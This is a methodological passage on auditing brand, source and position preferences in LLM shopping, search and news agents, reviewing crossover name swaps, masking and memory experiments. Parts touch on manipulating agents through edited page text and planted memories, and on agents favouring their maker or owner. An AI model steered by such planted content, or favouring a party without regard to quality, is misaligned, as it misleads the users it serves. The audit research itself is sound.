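| Model | Provider score | Position score |
|---|---|---|
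| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has the lowest provider score and the highest position score. Similarly, among groups of tools, position usually mattered little when one provider dominated and tended to decide the choice when none did, although a few groups had high provider and position scores. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly stands out.

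That is plausible, but the way the scores are calculated also pushes them in opposite directions. An agent that always picks the same tool has a position score of zero, because it chooses each of the five positions equally often as the list rotates. If it always picks the first tool instead, it chooses every tool equally often, so its provider score is zero. An agent that picks its favorite tool in half of its runs and the first tool in the other half scores 0.4 on both. DeepSeek's low provider score therefore doesn't show that it is nearly indifferent between providers, because its strong response to position may be hiding a preference.

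In the logit model, a strong position effect can hide a preference. Suppose the name of one of two options gives it a coefficient of 1. Without a position effect, the agent would choose that option 73% of the time. If the first slot has a coefficient of 4, the agent chooses it 99.3% of the time when it is listed first and 4.7% when it is listed second, for an average of 52%. The preference for the name is as strong as before, but the average looks like indifference. In principle, fitting the model can recover the preference because it uses the results for each order separately. But in 100 runs, 50 in each order, the agent would choose the option listed second fewer than three times on average, which is far too few for a reliable estimate.

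An agent may choose the first option every time. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models on tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets applications connect to tools from many developers. The competing tools did the same job and differed in one part of their metadata. The researchers rotated the tools so that each appeared equally often in each position. When two tools for placing orders differed only in a server or tool name, all five models chose the first one in 92–100% of trials. Qwen3.7-Plus chose the first in every trial, whichever part of the metadata differed.

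Each version of the tool then gets half of the choices because it appears first in half of the trials. A large enough position coefficient explains all the choices whatever the metadata coefficient is, so the data can't determine the metadata coefficient. The software may still report an estimate of it. For some pairs the estimate was close to zero, which could be mistaken for evidence that the metadata had no effect. In a comparison of three email tools with different server names, it was 5.64, which would be a huge effect if it were real. Li and colleagues warn that neither kind of estimate measures an effect.

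When a user wanted to copy someone in on an email and only one of two tools had a field for this, all five models, including Qwen3.7-Plus, chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was second. So a model that seems to choose by position alone can still respond to a difference that matters enough for the task. These trials don't show how strong a preference for a company would have to be to overcome position. Li and colleagues also turned thinking off where they could, which may have strengthened the position effects, given what Wadi and Ma found about reasoning effort.

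An auditor can catch position bias early by showing the agent each pair of options in both orders. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* does this with hotels and measures the effect of position separately from the effects of price, quality and brand. In one pair, GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper three-star hotel in both orders, and Gemma3 4B chose the more expensive four-star hotel in both, so position explains neither choice. An agent that always takes the first hotel will choose each one 50% of the time, but this isn't evidence that it is indifferent between them. The auditor should report that the test could not measure its preference.

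## Swapping and masking names

After balancing the order, the experimenter can change the name in four ways: exchange two real names, replace a real name with an invented one, hide the names, or show the same party under an alias. These tests measure different things, so a preference that is obvious in one can be missing from another.

### What each change measures

Swapping two real names gives only a relative result. Brand A may gain because the agent likes Brand A or because it avoids Brand B, and swapping Brand A with a different rival could reverse the result. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put short questions to 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often answered Nike when they had to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when they had to recommend one. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand the models finally picked after making a recommendation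 differed from the one they named. So Nike might beat an obscure brand in a swap and lose to Brooks. An auditor should swap the suspected favorite with several rivals, including famous ones.

Swapping names can also create odd combinations. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, had four models rank five product pages and changed the names on one of them. Pages whose brand and product did not belong together seemed to rank even lower because of the mismatch. A listing written in eBay's style but labeled "Home Depot" could rank lower for the same reason. The name effect will look too small if the mismatch hurts the listing with the favored name, and too large if it hurts the other listing.

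Replacing a real name with an invented one measures what the model's knowledge of the party adds, since training can't have taught the model anything about a company that doesn't exist. Monaco and colleagues replaced the brand, product name, technology names, product codes and web address on the page that had ranked closest to third in a trial run, so that it could move up or down. The page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting the same facts in a style meant to appeal to AI search engines made almost no difference. An invented name can still carry associations that affect the ranking. "PureGlow Essence" sounds like a face cream, and a made-up name that sounds like a tire company would probably do worse for the same product.

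Masking measures how much of the preference remains without the names, but it is hard to remove every name. Song and colleagues compiled a list of aliases for each site and replaced every match with "the website". For sites such as Target, Medium and Nature, whose names are also ordinary words, they replaced only the capitalized forms. They then searched the altered text again and dropped any case in which a name remained. Masking the titles and snippets but not the web addresses would have removed very little of the preference. When they restored only the addresses, over 80% of the total effect of revealing the source returned in nine of eleven models.

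An alias test replaces a party's name with another label for the same party, such as a web address, a social media handle or an abbreviation. If the agent's preference persists, it is for the party and not for one particular string of letters. The test is useful for a shop like Best Buy, because the word "Best" in its name could itself influence the agent.

### Four runs for each pair

The name swap by Song and colleagues uses a crossover design, in which every item appears under every condition. For each request, they looked for a matched pair of search results, one from a source the model had preferred in live search and one from a source it had avoided. If there were several, they took the pair nearest the top of the original results. They masked the source names in both texts and gave each item a bare web address, such as https://walmart.com/, so that only the address identified the source.

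The model then chose between the two items four times. In the table, X and Y are the listings, A is the preferred source, and B is the avoided one. The last three columns show which source the model would choose if it always took the listing with A's name, always took listing X, or always took the first listing.

| Run | First listing | Second listing | Follows A | Takes X | Takes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
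| 1 | X, labeled A | Y, labeled B | A | A | A |
| 2 | Y, labeled B | X, labeled A | A | A | B |
| 3 | X, labeled B | Y, labeled A | A | B | B |
| 4 | Y, labeled A | X, labeled B | A | B | A |

An agent that chooses only by name picks A in all four runs. An agent that chooses only by listing, or only by position, picks A in two. Two runs would not be enough to distinguish these agents. If we had only runs 1 and 2, an agent that always takes listing X would make the same choices as one that follows A's name. If we had only runs 1 and 4, an agent that always takes the first listing would also make the same choices as one that follows A's name.

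Let $T_+$ be the share of all choices that go to the item with the preferred source's address, and $T_-$ the share that go to the other. The name effect is the gap between them. The model must choose exactly one item, so the shares add up to 100% and the gap is

$$T_+ - T_- = 2T_+ - 100\%$$

The gaps varied a great deal between models and domains.

| Domain | Smallest gap (points) | $T_+$ | Largest gap (points) | $T_+$ |
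|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2, GPT-5.4-nano | 59.6% | 64.7, Llama-4-Maverick | 82.4% |
| Accommodation | 2.5, Llama-4-Scout | 51.2% | 24.1, GPT-5.4-nano | 62.0% |
| Scholarly search | 8.8, Qwen2.5-32B | 54.4% | 21.4, Llama-4-Maverick | 60.7% |

In shopping, Llama-4-Maverick made 1,156 choices, four for each of 289 pairs. It chose the item with the preferred shop's address over the one with the avoided shop's address 82.4% of the time. That rate is consistent with the name deciding all four choices for about 65% of the pairs, and the listing or position deciding the rest.

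GPT-5.4-nano had the smallest gap in shopping and the largest in accommodation, so a model that responds weakly to names in one domain may respond strongly in another. Gemini-3.7-Flash's accommodation gap of 13.3 points came from only 15 pairs and can't be distinguished from zero. Neither can the accommodation gaps for Llama-4-Scout (61 pairs) and Llama-3.1-8B (159 pairs).

Names mattered most in shopping, possibly because models guess missing prices from the shop. In hotel searches, the models avoided some sources just as strongly when they searched the live web. Facebook scored between 19 and 52 points below the average source. Changing the displayed address affected their choices much less, so the content of those pages probably accounts for much of the avoidance. The comparison is rough because agents in live search could select several results or none.

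These gaps also don't estimate the effect of an average name, because Song and colleagues paired sources that each model had favored with sources it had avoided. Two neutral sources would presumably show a smaller gap.

### One famous brand against nine invented ones

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports the most lopsided result with invented names. Chu and Hou gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands such as PureGlow Essence. All ten products had the same active ingredients, volume and price, and each had a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. To make sure the invented brands were unknown, they removed any name that had more than 100 Google results or that led any of the models to produce specific product knowledge.

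An agent with no preference would recommend the real brand in 10% of trials. The models recommended it in all 670, in English and in Chinese, for moisturizers, exfoliants, sunscreens and cleansers. A smaller test with Anker's USB cables and Duracell's batteries gave the same result in all 213 valid trials. The listings also differed in their brief, neutral descriptions. These are unlikely to explain 670 wins out of 670, but only a crossover would rule them out.

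This looks like an overwhelming preference, yet a small difference in quality was enough to overcome it. In a second experiment, the real brand faced one invented brand at a time. When the two had the same rating, the invented brand won 6.0% of the comparisons. With a tenth of a star more than the real brand, it won 64.3%. A straight line between these two results reaches 50% at

$$0.1 \times \frac{50 - 6.0}{64.3 - 6.0} \approx 0.075 \text{ stars}$$

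By the same method, a discount of 7.3% or 1.6 times as many reviews would also even the odds.

The 0.075 figure is interpolated between two points, and Chu and Hou describe the change between them as a sharp step. If the models react to any visible difference in ratings, a hundredth of a star might be enough. The figure also averages over models that behaved very differently. With an extra tenth of a star, the invented brand won 92% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. Its share with Claude Sonnet leveled off at about 42.5% even with larger rating advantages, so no advantage in the experiment brought it to 50% with that model.

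### The name as a tiebreaker

In another 14,395 trials, Chu and Hou varied the products' specifications, list positions and brands, and measured how much each affected the ranking. Specifications such as rating and price explained 82.4% of the variance, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. It may seem odd that brand explained so little of the variance when it decided 670 trials out of 670.

Both results make sense if the agent uses the name as a tiebreaker. It would compare the specifications first and consider the brand only when they don't decide the choice. It would then choose the famous brand every time among identical products, but ignore the brand whenever one product is clearly better. The average rankings fit this pattern. Products with high specifications came first and those with low specifications came last or nearly last, whether the brand was real or invented. The brand mattered much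 only with medium specifications, where the real brand ranked 1.5 on average and the invented one 5.6. The 1.2% is an average over all three situations.

Head-to-head comparisons show the same pattern. The real brand won 96.6% of the time when both products were good, 96.7% when both were bad, and 95.8% when only its own product was good. Having the better product did not raise its win rate above what its name had already achieved when the products were equal. When only the invented brand's product was good, the real brand won 3.0% of the time.

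The conditional logit model, which gives each product a fixed score, fits these data poorly. An invented brand with the same specifications won about 4.6% of head-to-head comparisons with the real brand, so the real brand's odds were about 21 to 1. The model therefore predicts that the real brand will beat nine such rivals 21 ÷ (21 + 9), or 70%, of the time, but it won 100% of the time. One recognizable name among nine unknown ones apparently decides the choice in a way that fixed scores don't capture.

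A selection rate at equal quality shows how consistently a name breaks ties, not how strong the preference is. An agent that slightly prefers CeraVe should choose it every time when everything else is equal, and so should an agent that strongly prefers it. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to improve the rival product in small steps until the agent switches. The share of variance explained by brand doesn't measure strength either, because it also depends on which products are in the experiment. If Chu and Hou had tested only medium specifications, the brand would have explained far more than 1.2% of the variance.

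A tiebreaker can also matter much more in live search than on a tidy list. An agent can easily see that a rating of 4.6 is higher than 4.5, but it may struggle to tell from a two-line snippet whether a pair of headphones cancels noise. It will therefore often be unsure which of two search results is better, and the name is more likely to affect its choice. This may partly explain why the agents in Song and colleagues' live searches so often passed over a better item from an avoided source.

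The name also can't break a tie unless the product reaches the model. Chu and Hou added a simple search step that compared the product descriptions with the user's request. When this step passed all ten products to the models and none had special marketing language, the models recommended the real brand every time. When it passed only the five closest matches, the real brand was never among them, so its selection rate fell to zero. An auditor who looked only at the final recommendations would then have found no sign of the preference.

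### Do models simply distrust unknown names?

CeraVe may win against invented brands only because the models are reluctant to recommend brands that weren't in their training data. In that case, any known brand would have won, and the result doesn't show a preference for CeraVe in particular.

Chu and Hou offer two replies. First, a model that refused to trust unknown names would recommend one only if it had a large advantage, but an unknown name needs an advantage of only about 0.07 stars for batteries and 0.13 for cables. Second, the same penalty for all unknown names would protect every famous brand equally. But when invented brands had an extra tenth of a star, the cable brand beat Anker in 43.4% of comparisons and the battery brand beat Duracell in 67.3%.

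The first reply rules out a veto on unknown names but not a small penalty, because only the difference between the two names affects the choice. A bonus of 0.075 stars for CeraVe and a penalty of 0.075 stars for PureGlow Essence would produce the same data. The second reply is weaker than it looks because Anker and Duracell sell different products, and a tenth of a star may count for more with batteries than with cables. The invented rivals also had different names in the two categories.

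A better test would keep the product the same and compare several real brands, some better known than others, with the same invented rival. Monaco and colleagues use a design of this kind, showing the same page under better-known brands, less-known brands and an invented one. If the models only avoided unfamiliar brands, all the familiar ones would do about equally well.

Swapping two real names largely avoids the problem. Models may well distrust unknown names, but they clearly also distinguish among the names they know. Every model in the study by Song and colleagues must have seen Facebook, Reddit and Expedia many times in training, yet many of the models avoid them. In the study by Parikh, the models often recommended a smaller specialist brand over the market leader, which is also evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

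### Identical content from different sources

Khan and colleagues matched the content more closely. For products, the name, price and description were identical and only the shop differed, which is realistic because many shops sell the same product. Two news outlets rarely publish the same article, so for news the researchers had a model write two different articles on each topic. For research papers, they paraphrased each title and abstract twice and compared the two paraphrases. Language models tend to prefer text written by a language model, so they might have favored a paraphrase over the original.

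If names didn't matter, every source would win about half its comparisons. The standard deviation of the win rates across 70 shops was 20.2 percentage points for Phi-4 and 18.3 for GPT-4.1-Mini, so some shops won far more often than others. For two very small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the standard deviation was zero. Khan and colleagues conclude that smaller models have weaker preferences. They may be right, but a model that chose by position alone would also have a standard deviation of zero, and very small models are the most likely to choose this way.

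The researchers then repeated the tests with web addresses and social media handles in place of the outlets' names. For most outlets and models, the ranking stayed close to the ranking by name, so the preferences are mostly for the organizations and not for the spelling of their names. Associated Press Fact Check was an exception. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred it in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its name, but in only 53% as @apfactcheck and 51% as x.com/apfactcheck. Its own web address did not cause such a drop.

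The model may not have recognized the handle, or it may give less weight to social media posts than to articles. The first explanation seems more likely, because the other outlets in that test also appeared under their handles, so a general bias against social media would have affected them all and mostly canceled out. The choice of label can therefore hide a preference. An auditor who tested GPT-4.1-Nano only with handles would conclude that it was nearly indifferent to AP Fact Check. A model that judges a source by how its label looks may also favor an impostor's account if the handle is convincing.

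### When a source preference looks like a political one

Several studies have found that language models select left-leaning news more often than right-leaning news. This could mean that the models prefer left-leaning content, or that they prefer the outlets that publish it. Khan and colleagues separated the two explanations with stories from AllSides, a site that collects coverage of the same event from the left, the center and the right. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose which of three articles, one from each political leaning, had the best journalistic standards. The researchers balanced the order of the articles.

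They first hid the outlets' names and then showed them, and the models' choices changed substantially. Next they swapped the names, so that articles from right-leaning outlets appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist ones, and vice versa. The choices followed the names, and right-leaning stories did well under the swapped labels. The models' rankings of the outlets in the earlier tests with matched content predicted the direction of the shift. Smaller models, which had shown weaker source preferences in those tests, were less affected.

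Much of what looks like a preference for left-leaning stories is therefore a preference for certain outlets. Training the models on more conservative arguments to correct it would address the wrong problem. Politics may still matter, though, because an outlet's name signals both its political leaning and its reputation for accuracy, and swapping a left-leaning outlet with a right-leaning one changes both. A model may favor the BBC over Breitbart because of the BBC's reputation for checking facts or because of Breitbart's politics. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could swap outlets with the same political leaning but different reputations for accuracy, and then outlets with similar reputations but different leanings.

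### When it is reasonable to follow a name

Names carry true information, which is the main objection to treating these results as evidence of loyalty. A sensible shopper who knows nothing else about two pairs of headphones will buy the pair from the maker with the better record. Song and colleagues found that the sources models prefer also tend to have items that meet more of the user's requirements. An agent that chooses by name may therefore be making a reasonable guess about quality.

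Some simple statistics show how much a name should count. Suppose Brand A's headphones deserve 4.4 stars on average and Brand B's deserve 4.0, and that individual products within each brand vary around the average with a standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of 0.2 stars. A listing from either brand shows a rating $r$ of 4.3, which has a standard error $\sigma_r$. If all the errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of the product's quality is a weighted average of the brand's average $\mu$ and the rating:

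$$\hat{q} = w\,\mu + (1-w)\,r, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

With only a few reviews, $\sigma_r$ might be 0.2. The weight on the brand is then one half, and the estimates are 4.35 stars for Brand A and 4.15 for Brand B. With thousands of reviews, $\sigma_r$ might be 0.05. The weight falls to 6%, and the estimates are 4.31 and 4.28. In both cases, a shopper who wants the better product should choose Brand A every time, so the 670 wins out of 670 are compatible with sensible inference. Under this calculation, the brand should count for less as the listing becomes more informative, and a clearly better product from Brand B should win.

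Several of the results fit this prediction. In the study by Chu and Hou, a tenth of a star was enough to overturn two of the three models' preference for the famous brand. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, models favored the medical journal for health papers but not for computer vision papers.

Other results don't fit. Khan and colleagues described news outlets by their age alone, in some tests as "established in" a certain year and in others as a number of years old. The models judged the outlets' prestige differently depending on the wording, though both wordings state the same fact. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims from different sources. The claims were invented so that the models could not have learned which was true. The models consistently ranked sources by credibility, which seems reasonable, but repeating a less credible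 source's claim could reverse their preference, even though repetition alone adds no evidence.

Preferences that depend on who made the model are also hard to explain as inference about quality, because a name that only conveyed information about quality should have similar effects on models with similar training data. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did, so models don't always favor their maker's products.

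An auditor can check whether a name counts for more than it should by comparing two numbers. One is how much better a rival product has to be before the agent switches to it. The other is how much better the favored brand's products are than their listings suggest, judged by returns, independent tests or another measure not in the listings. If Brand A's headphones are on average a twentieth of a star better than their listings suggest, and the agent gives up half a star to get them, the name affects the choice by more than the information it carries can justify. None of the name experiments described here includes such a comparison. The comparison would also miss some loyalties. The auditor could swap a suspected beneficiary with a comparable rival, but a model trained to favor a company only when the products are equally good would switch as soon as the rival's product was visibly better,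 just as an honest model would.

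## Neutralizing retrieved content, instructions and memory

A name swap can't rule out that the preference comes from retrieved text, instructions or memories that praise Brand A, so the experimenter has to neutralize these too. The experimenter can delete the text, equalize it by giving every candidate the same text, or trim it by keeping the facts and removing only the parts that identify a party or persuade, such as "the best headphones we have ever tested".

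These methods can give opposite results for the same agent. In the earlier example, Brand A's headphones deserve 4.4 stars on average and Brand B's deserve 4.0. Suppose the agent compares a Brand A pair rated 4.2 with a Brand B pair rated 4.4, both with thousands of reviews. With that many reviews, a sensible shopper would give the brand's average a weight of only 6% and buy Brand B. But Brand A's page quotes a glowing review, and the agent buys Brand A.

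| Method | What the agent can still use | Estimated stars, A and B | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete ratings and descriptions | The names | 4.40 and 4.00 | A |
| Give both listings the same text and a 4.3 rating | The names and equal ratings | 4.31 and 4.28 | A, narrowly |
| Trim the glowing review | The names and the real ratings | 4.21 and 4.38 | B |

An experimenter who tried only deletion would conclude that the review made no difference, since the agent buys Brand A with or without it. Trimming shows that the review decided the purchase. Deletion hid this effect because it also removed the ratings, which favored Brand B, and left the agent with only the brands' reputations.

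Trimming usually comes closest to measuring what an auditor wants to know, but someone has to decide what counts as persuasion. "Waterproof to 50 meters", for example, is both a fact and a selling point. In the MIT Media Lab experiments mentioned earlier, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem by dropping products instead of editing them (*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*). They used a language model to screen out products with phrases such as "top-rated" in their titles, as well as multi-packs and bundles, which are a kind of discount.

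### Hiding sources and restoring them

In the largest trimming experiment, Song and colleagues had eleven models choose from their own saved search results in three versions: with web addresses and source names hidden, with only the addresses restored, and unaltered. They calculated separate preference scores for each version and tracked the sources that each model had preferred or avoided in live search.

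Restoring everything moved preferred sources up by 5.8 points on average and avoided ones down by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models, restoring the addresses alone produced over 80% of this shift. Names in the text may still matter, because they carry the same information as the addresses, and whichever is restored first will appear to cause most of the shift. If the researchers had restored the names first, the addresses might have seemed unimportant.

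Luck could explain some of the change. A source labeled "preferred" partly by chance in the original runs would tend to score lower in any new run, even if hiding had no effect. But the hidden and address-only versions were both new runs, and most of the change occurred between them, so luck can't explain most of it.

Hiding the sources weakened the preference without removing it. Among the most frequent sources, the preferred ones had a median score of +15 and the avoided ones −18, so a change of about six points probably leaves more than half of the preference in place. (The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of sources.)

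This remainder doesn't establish a preference for the party that is independent of its name. Some of it may reflect merit that the list of requirements leaves out, or errors by the judge that matched the items. Some may come from incomplete hiding of the source's identity. The software replaced a source's name only in that source's own listings, so a Reddit thread about Walmart would still contain "Walmart". The agent's search query also stayed on the screen unchanged. A model may also recognize a site from its style, as with the eBay rug listing described earlier.

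If models recognize hidden sources, 5.8 points underestimates how much the source matters. An auditor could check by asking the model to guess where each masked listing came from. If the remaining preference is much stronger for the listings it guesses correctly, recognition is a likely cause, although those listings may also differ in other ways.

### When information is missing

Deleting a fact can strengthen a preference, because the agent may guess the missing fact from the party's reputation. The same-price test by Song and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives an idea of the size of this effect. The table shows how often five models chose a preferred shop's product over an equally suitable one from an avoided shop, before and after both listings received the same price. The last column converts the change into odds.

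| Model | Original listings | Same price added | Change in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | −28.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | −17.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | −7.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | −3.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | −2.8 | 1.8 |

Measured in odds, the added price affected GPT-5.4-nano the least. Qwen3.5-27B seems the least affected in percentage points, but its rate started so close to 100% that even a substantial change in its preference could move the rate only a little.

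All five models still chose the preferred shop's product more than half the time. The sources apparently stayed with their own listings in this test, so other differences between the products may explain part of the remaining preference.

When a listing leaves out the price, a model may favor a shop that it assumes is cheap, as in the Walmart example above. It may also favor a shop with a reputation for complete listings. In one case, a model chose a rug from Home Depot over one from eBay because Home Depot was more likely to state a clear price.

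An experimenter who suspects that a price or rating causes a preference should set it to the same value for every candidate instead of deleting it. The same applies to reviews. If the real page has reviews and the test page has none, the agent may rely on the brand much more in the test than it would for a user.

### The agent writes its own queries

So far the list of results has been held fixed. A working agent helps create that list, so retrieved content is harder to treat as an outside cause of the agent's preference.

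Suppose an ordinary search for headphones returns two Brand A listings out of ten. The agent chooses at random from whatever it finds, but in half of its runs it searches for "Brand A headphones", and then eight of the ten results are Brand A's. Its selection rate for Brand A is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50\%$$

Replaying a saved list of search results doesn't show that the preference is in the query. With an ordinary list, Brand A gets 20% of the choices, its fair share, and the agent looks impartial. With a list from a search that named Brand A, it gets 80%, and the search results appear to be the cause.

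The simplest check is to read the model's search queries. Monaco and colleagues count how often a brand appears in GPT's first query, which it writes before receiving any web results. If the user didn't mention the brand, it must come from the model's weights or from standing context such as memory. The same check can expose a preference for a person, as when xAI's Grok searched for its owner's views. Monaco and colleagues also compare how often a model mentions each brand with web search turned on and off. If turning search off barely changes a brand's share of mentions, the search results probably aren't the reason for that share.

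Later queries are harder to interpret. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), agents often rewrite their queries using what they have already retrieved and the conversation so far, so a brand in the third query may come from the first page of results. The study also found that the search engines behind these agents return few results and strongly favor certain domains, so even a query that names no brand doesn't produce a neutral list.

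### Frozen results and fixed search tools

Replaying saved search results makes it possible to test how a model selects from results separately from how it searches. Song and colleagues saved each model's request, queries, reasoning and search results, then changed only the source information for the replays. They compared digital fingerprints of the saved text to make sure nothing else had changed.

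A frozen replay keeps the model's earlier reasoning as well as its results. If the model wrote "Walmart will probably have this" before it searched, that sentence stays in the context even after the experimenter masks Walmart's name in the listings. An auditor should search the saved reasoning for the party's name and drop or edit the cases where it appears.

A less restrictive method lets the agent search but controls what comes back. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents software for this called TRACE. In its first experiment, each agent wrote its own query, but the search tool returned the same ten articles whatever the agent asked. A second tool returned saved copies of the pages, so the agent could also decide which to open. Researchers can still inspect the queries, but the queries can't change the candidates. However, the results may not fit an unusual query, and that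 mismatch could affect the agent's behavior.

Both methods take away some of the agent's choices, which can change the result. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) used a fixed collection of documents but let agents write their own search queries and choose which documents to open. The order of the first evidence seemed to affect final answers more in this setting than when agents received all the evidence at the start. A replay that gives the agent everything at once may therefore underestimate how much an early result affects the answer.

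Another useful control is a search that returns nothing. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) used one in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* to test whether retrieved text or the act of searching changed an agent's ranking. They gave models seven listings, one of which contained an unfamiliar term, and had a mock search for that term return no results. For most of the eight main models and four kinds of listing, that listing's chance of ranking in the top two stayed close to its level without any intervention. The rankings of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had responded strongly to retrieved text in other tests, but both returned to that level when the search found nothing.

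The exceptions were GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, which ranked the item slightly lower among beauty products after the empty search, perhaps because they treated the lack of information as a reason for caution. Because an empty result can itself shift the ranking, an auditor who uses one to neutralize retrieved text should also run the agent with no search tool and compare the two runs.

### Editing pages before the agent reads them

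Saved lists don't work well for an agent that clicks through a website. Cherep and colleagues built ABxLab, which sits between the site and the agent. The site sends a page $o$, ABxLab applies an edit $I$, and the agent reads the edited page $I(o)$. The edit can change a price or add a line of text while the rest of the site works as before. The control runs use the same set-up with no edit.

In the main experiment, 17 models each had two products open in separate tabs and had to put one in the cart. Some runs added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" The first set of product pairs had ratings and prices that were close but usually not identical. The second had identical ratings. For the third, the researchers reused the second set and edited the prices to match.

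When the products' ratings, and then their prices, were made equal, the remaining differences had more effect on the models' choices. For GPT-5, being the cheaper product raised the chance of selection by 24.5 percentage points in the first set and by 75.5 points in the second, where ratings were equal. An added line raised it by 13.4 points in the first set, 21.7 in the second and 53.3 in the third, where prices were equal too. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, product order had almost no effect in the first set, but the product shown first was at a 47.4-point disadvantage in the third. The products also changed between the first and second sets, so the comparison between the second and third is cleaner.

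A brand name could well, like the added line, have little effect until ratings and prices are equal. That would fit the earlier finding that famous skincare brands win ties but often lose to a slightly better rating. If so, when an experimenter equalizes ratings and sees a stronger preference for Brand A, that preference already existed but was masked by the difference in ratings.

Editing the prices tested whether the models recognized cheap products by some other sign, such as a plainer description. Most masking experiments lack this check. If the models had relied on such a sign, the originally cheaper product would have kept its advantage after the edit. But that advantage disappeared. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product fell from 93.2 points to −4.6, which can't be distinguished from zero. An auditor who masks a brand name can look for the same drop. If the preference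 stays, the model may be recognizing the brand in another way, or the products may differ in something else.

These experiments used a test shop whose pages respond the same way every time. Cherep and colleagues say on the project's website that the tool can edit any existing site. On a real shop's site, stock and prices may change during the test, so it's safer to alternate edited and unedited runs than to finish one kind before starting the other. The edit also has to reach every page where the information appears, because an agent that reads one price on the product page and another in the cart may react to the discrepancy.

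### Instructions that stay in place

The system prompt is present in every run, so repeating the task won't reveal its effect. The experimenter has to replace it, preferably with a short prompt that describes the task and mentions no party.

Adding an instruction to ignore the party is a poor substitute. Song and colleagues told five models that a listing's web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price", and the selection rate of the preferred shop's product barely changed (by between −1.1 and +1.3 points). As described earlier, the models did respond when the prompt said that the other shop was usually cheap. Giving a model a new assumption about a shop seems to work better than telling it to have none. But this adds a bias in the other direction, so the result no longer shows what the model does with a neutral prompt.

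A sentence about the user can affect an agent's choice even more than one about a shop. Cherep and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of the user they were shopping for. When the description said the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts", an expert's endorsement on the page had almost no effect. When it said the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed the endorsement nearly every time, and ratings and prices mostly stopped affecting their choices. A test without any user description can therefore give misleading results for users who have one.

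Pi, the open-source agent software on which TRACE runs, normally loads any instruction files, skills and extensions it finds on the computer, so a researcher's own settings could leak into the experiment unnoticed. Hagar turned this feature off, started every run in an empty workspace and recorded the full text sent to the model.

An auditor of a commercial product usually can't do this, because the company doesn't reveal all of the product's instructions. Calling the same model directly with a neutral prompt may help. If the preference disappears, the product's instructions, tools or memory are the likely cause.

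### What a remembered preference does

Hagar used TRACE to test stored memories. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 U.S. midterm elections. For each question they had the same ten articles, three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agent had either no memory or a short one, such as "The user likes to read [publisher]." It got no instructions on how to use the memory. Every run with a memory had a matching run without one, with the articles in the same order. The test included 3,000 runs in total.

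When the memory named a publisher as preferred, that publisher appeared among the first three citations more often, by 33 percentage points if it was left-leaning or centrist and by 39 points if it was right-leaning. With GPT-6 Luna, the right-leaning publisher's share rose from 8% to 58% of answers.

The effect shows up differently depending on how many sources a model cites. The GPT models cited about three articles per answer, so the memory often determined whether the publisher was cited at all. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, and the share of their answers that cited the publisher anywhere rose by at most 16 points, while the share that cited it first rose by 10 to 54 points. An auditor who only counted citations would have missed most of the effect in the Claude models.

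Citing an outlet that the user likes is arguably good service, but the same mechanism would also work for a memory the user never meant to create, such as one from the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier. The experiment measures only part of a memory's possible effect because the search results were fixed. In ordinary use, the agent could also include a remembered publisher in its query and retrieve more of that publisher's articles.

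Deleting only the memories that name the suspected party isn't enough. When the memory said that the user was a Republican, the first three citations shifted to the right by about as much as if one left-leaning source had been replaced with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media had a similar effect. It also raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited a misleading article from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited one. Neither memory named a publisher, so a search for publishers' names would have missed both.

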